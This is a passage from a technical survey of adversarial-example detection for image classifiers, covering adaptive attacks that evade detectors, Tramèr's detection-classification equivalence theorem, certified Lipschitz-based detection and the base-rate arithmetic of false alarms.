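Adaptation worked better than training from scratch in most cases, with an overall AUC of 87.7% compared with 84.0%. It did worse with 1% of the data on CIFAR-10 (420 images) and STL-10 (91 images). It became better somewhere between 420 and 2,100 images on CIFAR-10 and between 910 and 2,275 on STL-10. On SVHN, it was better from the smallest amount of data onward.

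The amount of training varied with the amount of data, so their effects are hard to separate. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both options trained for five epochs of at most 20 batches of 128 images. The 91 STL-10 images fit into one batch, so training on them took only about five updates. Even with the full data set, a detector trained from scratch got at most 100 updates, whereas the adapted detector started from a graph network that had already trained for up to 200. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, although on SVHN the detector trained from scratch got up to 600 updates and still did much worse than the adapted one.

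The gain may also come from using a second network rather than from what the old detector learned. Without the correction, the adapted detector had an AUC of 81.9%, lower than that of a detector trained from scratch. The AUC was also 81.9% with a correction that did not use the old network's vectors. The full version uses vectors from both networks, and an image altered to fool one may be represented differently in the other. Training a detector from scratch on both networks would test this explanation.

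The attacks may not have accounted for this second source of information. The method blocks gradients through the old network's vectors during training. If the researchers also blocked them during the attacks, the attacker ignored one of the ways the image affects the score.

As with the earlier detectors, the threshold carried over less well than the score. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the adapted detector classified only 70.8% of images correctly. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with the same AUC would reach about 79% accuracy at its best threshold.

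All the images in this study were 32 by 32 pixels, including those from STL-10, which the researchers had shrunk. Such results may not hold for more varied data. In *GeoDetect*, k-NN distance detected an attack well on CIFAR-10 but failed against the same attack on ImageNet.

### Comparing geometry across 48 networks

Finding the same pattern in many networks does not show that a detector can be reused across them. Paiton and colleagues, for example, found that adversarial training flattened the boundaries in two network designs, but they did not build a detector. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared 48 small networks, each trained on the same 1,000 MNIST digits. Three were trained normally, and the other 45 were trained adversarially with one of three attacks at one of five budgets.

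They measured how far an attack moved an image's representation in the last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They also counted how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours included its original. They took both measurements in a three-dimensional map of the representations, drawn by a procedure that links each attacked image to its original. This link may make the two look closer than they are.

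The networks trained on the "ℓ∞ attack" lost the least accuracy under that attack. But at the three largest budgets, their representations moved farther, averaged over all three attacks, than those of the other two adversarially trained groups. At the largest budget, only 30% of their attacked images still had the original among their ten nearest neighbours. The FGSM-trained networks had the most stable representations. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that defences can rank in opposite orders on robust accuracy and geometric stability.

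The reversal depends on how they define the attacks. With g as the gradient of the loss, the three attacks change the image by

- FGSM: ε · sign(g)
- ℓ2 attack: ε · g / ‖g‖₂
- ℓ∞ attack: ε · g / ‖g‖∞

The third formula, the ℓ∞ attack, divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixels with the largest gradient move by the full ε. If the gradient is 1 at one pixel and 0.1 at the other 783, then to first order FGSM raises the loss by 79.3ε and the ℓ∞ attack by only 8.8ε, although both have the same ℓ∞ budget. When the loss is linear, FGSM is the strongest single step under that budget.

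The measurements confirm that this ℓ∞ attack is weak. At the same ε, an ordinary network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. The accuracy test was therefore easy for the ℓ∞-trained networks, but the average for geometric stability also included FGSM.

Under one common attack, FGSM at the largest budget, the two measures agree on the order:

| Training | Loss of accuracy (points) | Relative movement of representations |
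|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty and see this as a reason to report geometry as well as accuracy. The two do improve by different amounts in the table, where training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the movement of representations by 28%.

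In all 45 combinations of training method, budget and attack in the study, the adversarially trained networks' representations moved no farther on average than those of the ordinary networks. This is good evidence for the pattern in small networks of one design, trained on a few digits and attacked with single steps. The researchers suggest using such shifts to detect attacks, but measuring a shift requires the clean original, which a detector doesn't have.

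## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates in the preceding sections come from attacks designed only to change the label. Each attack produced one adversarial example per image, out of a very large set of possible ones, and the detector relied on some property of the examples produced this way. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for examples without that property.

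### Typical and necessary properties

Let s be a detector's score, τ its threshold and a(x) the adversarial example that a particular attack makes from the image x. An ordinary test measures how often

s(a(x)) > τ

A detector that no attacker can evade within the budget ε has to meet a stricter condition:

the smallest s(x + δ), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that changes the label, is > τ

If the first inequality usually holds, that attack usually produces high scores. Only the second implies that every adversarial example has a high score. Suppose an image has a million adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size, and 10,000 of them have ordinary scores. If an attack picks one at random, the detector catches it 99% of the time, but an attacker who can search for a low score always evades detection.

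Adversarial versions of MNIST digits differ from clean digits most in the directions in which clean digits vary least, as the off-manifold argument predicts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to pixels at the border of the image, which are almost always zero in clean digits and which ordinary attacks change slightly. Attacks that made no changes in the low-variance directions also succeeded, and the difference didn't appear on CIFAR-10.

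### Detection rates that remained

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first knew nothing about the detector, the second knew its type but not its trained parameters, and the third knew everything. Even against the first, six detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. One detector, a network that took the classifier's hidden-layer activations as input, had detected 99% of simple attacks. It caught only 81% of adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

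None of the ten detectors withstood the attacker who had full knowledge, though some forced that attacker to make larger changes. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation with and without each detector.

| Detector | Data set | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
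| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The last three rows cover the two scores of Feinman and colleagues. On MNIST, people begin to notice changes of this size. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 1.1 is still invisible, and kernel density offered no protection there to begin with. How well the dropout score appears to work depends heavily on the tester's persistence. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it left 60% of the examples detected, but a better one succeeded 98% of the time.

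The detector of Ma and colleagues, which uses local intrinsic dimension (LID), did no better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested it on high-confidence adversarial examples made without regard to the detector. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, these examples reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID is a fundamental property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and their result favours the by-product explanation.

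Ma and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack themselves, with a success rate of 0%. The attack had no limit on the size of its changes, and with enough change an attacker can always turn one picture into another. The result should have been a warning that the attack's search had failed.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen of these defences and found all of them weaker than claimed.

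One detector, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to the input and checks how much the logits change. Its claimed detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%, below its false positive rate, when the attacker knew the detector. It had relied on ordinary attacks' tendency to stop abnormally close to the decision boundary or to produce abnormally high confidence. A second detector required an input to be stable under random noise and also close to the boundary in some direction, as clean images are. Adversarial examples can meet both conditions, which the design assumed was impossible, and an attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with no detections.

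The most resistant detectors in the study were trained adversarially. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Even 37% was below the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector.

Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops only that attack. They recommend designing the attack by hand for each defence. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors, so detectors have lacked a common benchmark like the one RobustBench provides for classifiers.

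### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A theorem can replace that yardstick. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. The detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

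From any such detector one can construct a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will still find an accepted input, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another input x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. Since the detector accepted x′, its label is also correct.

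For example, a cat image is at 0 on a line and a dog image is at 10. A detector labels inputs up to 1 "cat" and inputs from 9 on "dog", and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 8 on both images. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, where the detector accepts only inputs it labels "cat", so it answers "cat". Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one.

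The search is infeasible in practice for images, because trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10⁹²⁴ runs of the detector. The construction still matters because it needs no additional training data.

The converse also holds for the usual pixel norms. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, we can build a detector that rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If an attacker moves x by ε to x̂, the midpoint is ε/2 from both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector rejects x̂ if its label is wrong. Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof requires the midpoint to exist. If distance is the number of replaced tokens, there is no prompt halfway between two prompts that differ in one token, and robustness at distance 1/2 only means that the classifier is correct on clean prompts.

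### What the theorem implies for published claims

If a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, then a computationally inefficient classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy with detection as at least 100% minus the rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors. The table shows four of the detectors.

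| Detector | Test | Claimed, with detection, at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, ℓ2, ε = 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Logits under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

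Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. It is much more likely that their detection rates don't hold against every attack than that their designers made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, since most of the rates were measured against fixed attacks. This argument doesn't apply to a paper that claims only to detect those particular attacks.

Passing this check is only weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' claim was one of the two that looked plausible, but their detection rate still fell to 0%.

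The theorem shows that detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance. This doesn't make detection impossible, because nobody has shown that robust classification is impossible, and human vision suggests that it isn't. The constructed classifier also uses unlimited computation, so an efficient robust detector could exist even if no efficient robust classifier did. Tramèr doubts that such a gap exists because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust classification therefore seems to be limited by data rather than computation, and the construction adds no data. This reason for doubt is empirical, and future methods could remove it.

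### Limited attackers and random references

The theorem assumes an attacker who can find any weakness within the budget. Real attackers may know less. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), on classifiers for particle physics, tested detectors on altered events generated in other training runs. The fooling ratio was about 5% to 8% after discounting the events that the detector caught, which is lower than adversarial training achieved. This ratio does not account for clean events that the detector removes by mistake.

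This protection may not last once the attacker expects a detector. In the 2017 tests, an attacker without access to the detector trained a substitute on separate data and built adversarial examples against it. 98% of these examples worked against the detector that uses an extra class for adversarial inputs. Their perturbations had an average length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an unprotected network. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and query it.

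A detector that measures distances to clean images can keep those images secret or draw a new batch for each input, so that attackers can't know the exact score in advance. But an attacker can draw their own batches from the same kind of data and lower the average score over them. Only the random variation in the score stays hidden, and increasing it would also spread out the scores of clean images and cause more false alarms.

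Attackers have weakened detectors without access to the detector's own data. On MNIST, an attacker with 5% of the training images evaded a kernel density detector built on the other 95%, without making larger changes to the images. In the strongest recent test, in *GeoDetect*, the attacker and detector also used different batches, and the AUC of k-NN distance still fell to between 50% and 75%. Adding randomness inside the network through dropout has worked better. It multiplied the required perturbation by about five on CIFAR-10, and was the only one of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner tested that they did not consider completely broken.

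### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector that attackers can evade may still make evasion harder. Researchers should measure that difficulty by how much an attacker has to change the input or by the share of attempts that fail. Computing time is a poor measure because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one is no less dangerous.

More designers now train and test against attacks aimed at the detector, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did for GraphRectify. Their *Learning to Verify* (2026) is the most direct recent attempt. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, on examples designed to fool both networks. The detection score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The table gives the results, in percent, for attacks on both networks at once. The ℓ∞ attack is the PGD variant used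 in training, with a budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2 attack has a budget of 3.0.

| Data set | AUC, ℓ∞ | Detected at 5% false positives, ℓ∞ | AUC, ℓ2 | Detected at 5% false positives, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 80.8 | 41.7 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 | 79.9 | 46.9 | 87.9 | 62.0 |

Two other ℓ∞ attacks, neither used in training, gave almost the same results as PGD. The resistance is real but modest, since between 51% and 57% of the PGD examples that fooled the classifier also got past the thresholds in use. An attacker whose attempts were independent would need fewer than two attempts on average.

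Under the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the detector flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones, even though the AUC was well above 50%. The test was severe because the attack's ℓ2 budget was 3.0, while the changes used in training had an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 on these 32 by 32 colour images. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels. If the networks received them at that size, the training changes could reach a length of 5.2, which would explain the much better result on STL-10.

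During training, the method also steers the examples towards the typical hidden activations of the wrong class, so that an unusual position can't reveal them. Removing this guidance mainly affected clean accuracy. Most of the resistance came from adversarial training of the detector against an attacker who knows the verifier.

### Certified detection

A certificate replaces the search for stronger attacks with a proof. Suppose that a change of length at most ε can alter the difference between any two logits by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If the correct logit is the largest on the clean image and such a change makes another logit overtake it, the new lead is at most Lε. A detector that rejects every input whose highest logit leads the second highest by Lε or less therefore catches every successful attack of this size, however the attacker found it. With L =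 10 and ε = 0.5, it rejects all inputs with a lead of 5 or less.

The detector also raises false alarms. If a clean image lies within ε of the decision boundary, its lead is also at most Lε, so the detector has to reject it. Even a better estimate of L cannot prevent this. Paiton and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 image they tested was within 0.5 of the boundary for the ordinary ResNet-50, and that 28% were within that distance for the adversarially trained one.

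Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, found very similar numbers on another network, VGG16. One of their detectors flagged 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.5. After the classifier was adversarially trained, the detector flagged 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacks. Certified detection is therefore practical to the extent that the classifier is already robust, as Tramèr's converse theorem suggests.

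For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful L that is valid everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On VGG16, their detectors rejected every adversarial example they tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them, because the estimate might be too low for the rest. A more cautious estimate raised the certified share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but caused more false alarms and took longer to run. The paper says that adaptive attackers can't bypass the certificate, which is true if L is valid everywhere. But when L is estimated locally, an attacker can look for inputs where the estimate is too low, so the certified share describes only the attacks that were tested.

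Distances between representations can also provide a guarantee. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) models how close training examples of two different classes come to each other in a network's representation. If the network stretches any change in the image by at most a known factor K, a small change can't move the representation to the wrong class. Suppose the classes are at least 10 apart, the classifier abstains on anything more than 4 from its nearest examples, and K is 20. The representation then has to move by at least 6, which requires a change of at least 0.3 in the image. For images made by altering training examples, the paper guarantees that, with a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains or the change exceeds a lower bound.

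In Tramèr's 2021 comparison, the best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the accuracies were 32% and 33%. The option to reject inputs therefore let certified methods tolerate perturbations about twice as large at similar accuracy, almost exactly the factor of two that the theorem allows.

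### How many alarms are right

As the first section showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even if no one tries to evade the detector. In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, and the detector catches a share t of them and flags a share f of clean inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier example, one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector flags 95% of adversarial inputs and 5% of clean ones. About 2% of its alarms are then correct. Detecting every adversarial input would hardly raise that share. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The table applies the same base rate to this section's detectors.

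| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack | 38.8% | 5% | 0.8% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 21.5% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Lipschitz detector, adversarially trained VGG16, ε = 0.5 | 99% | 32.2% | 0.3% |
| Lipschitz detector, vision transformer, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

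The last row looks best partly because its budget is very small. This transformer usually takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over an image of that size alters each value by about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for a second proof of identity at a face-recognition gate, sending an upload to a human moderator, or bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop. Asking one legitimate user in twenty for a password is a minor nuisance, but a car that stops for one clean camera frame in twenty can't be driven.
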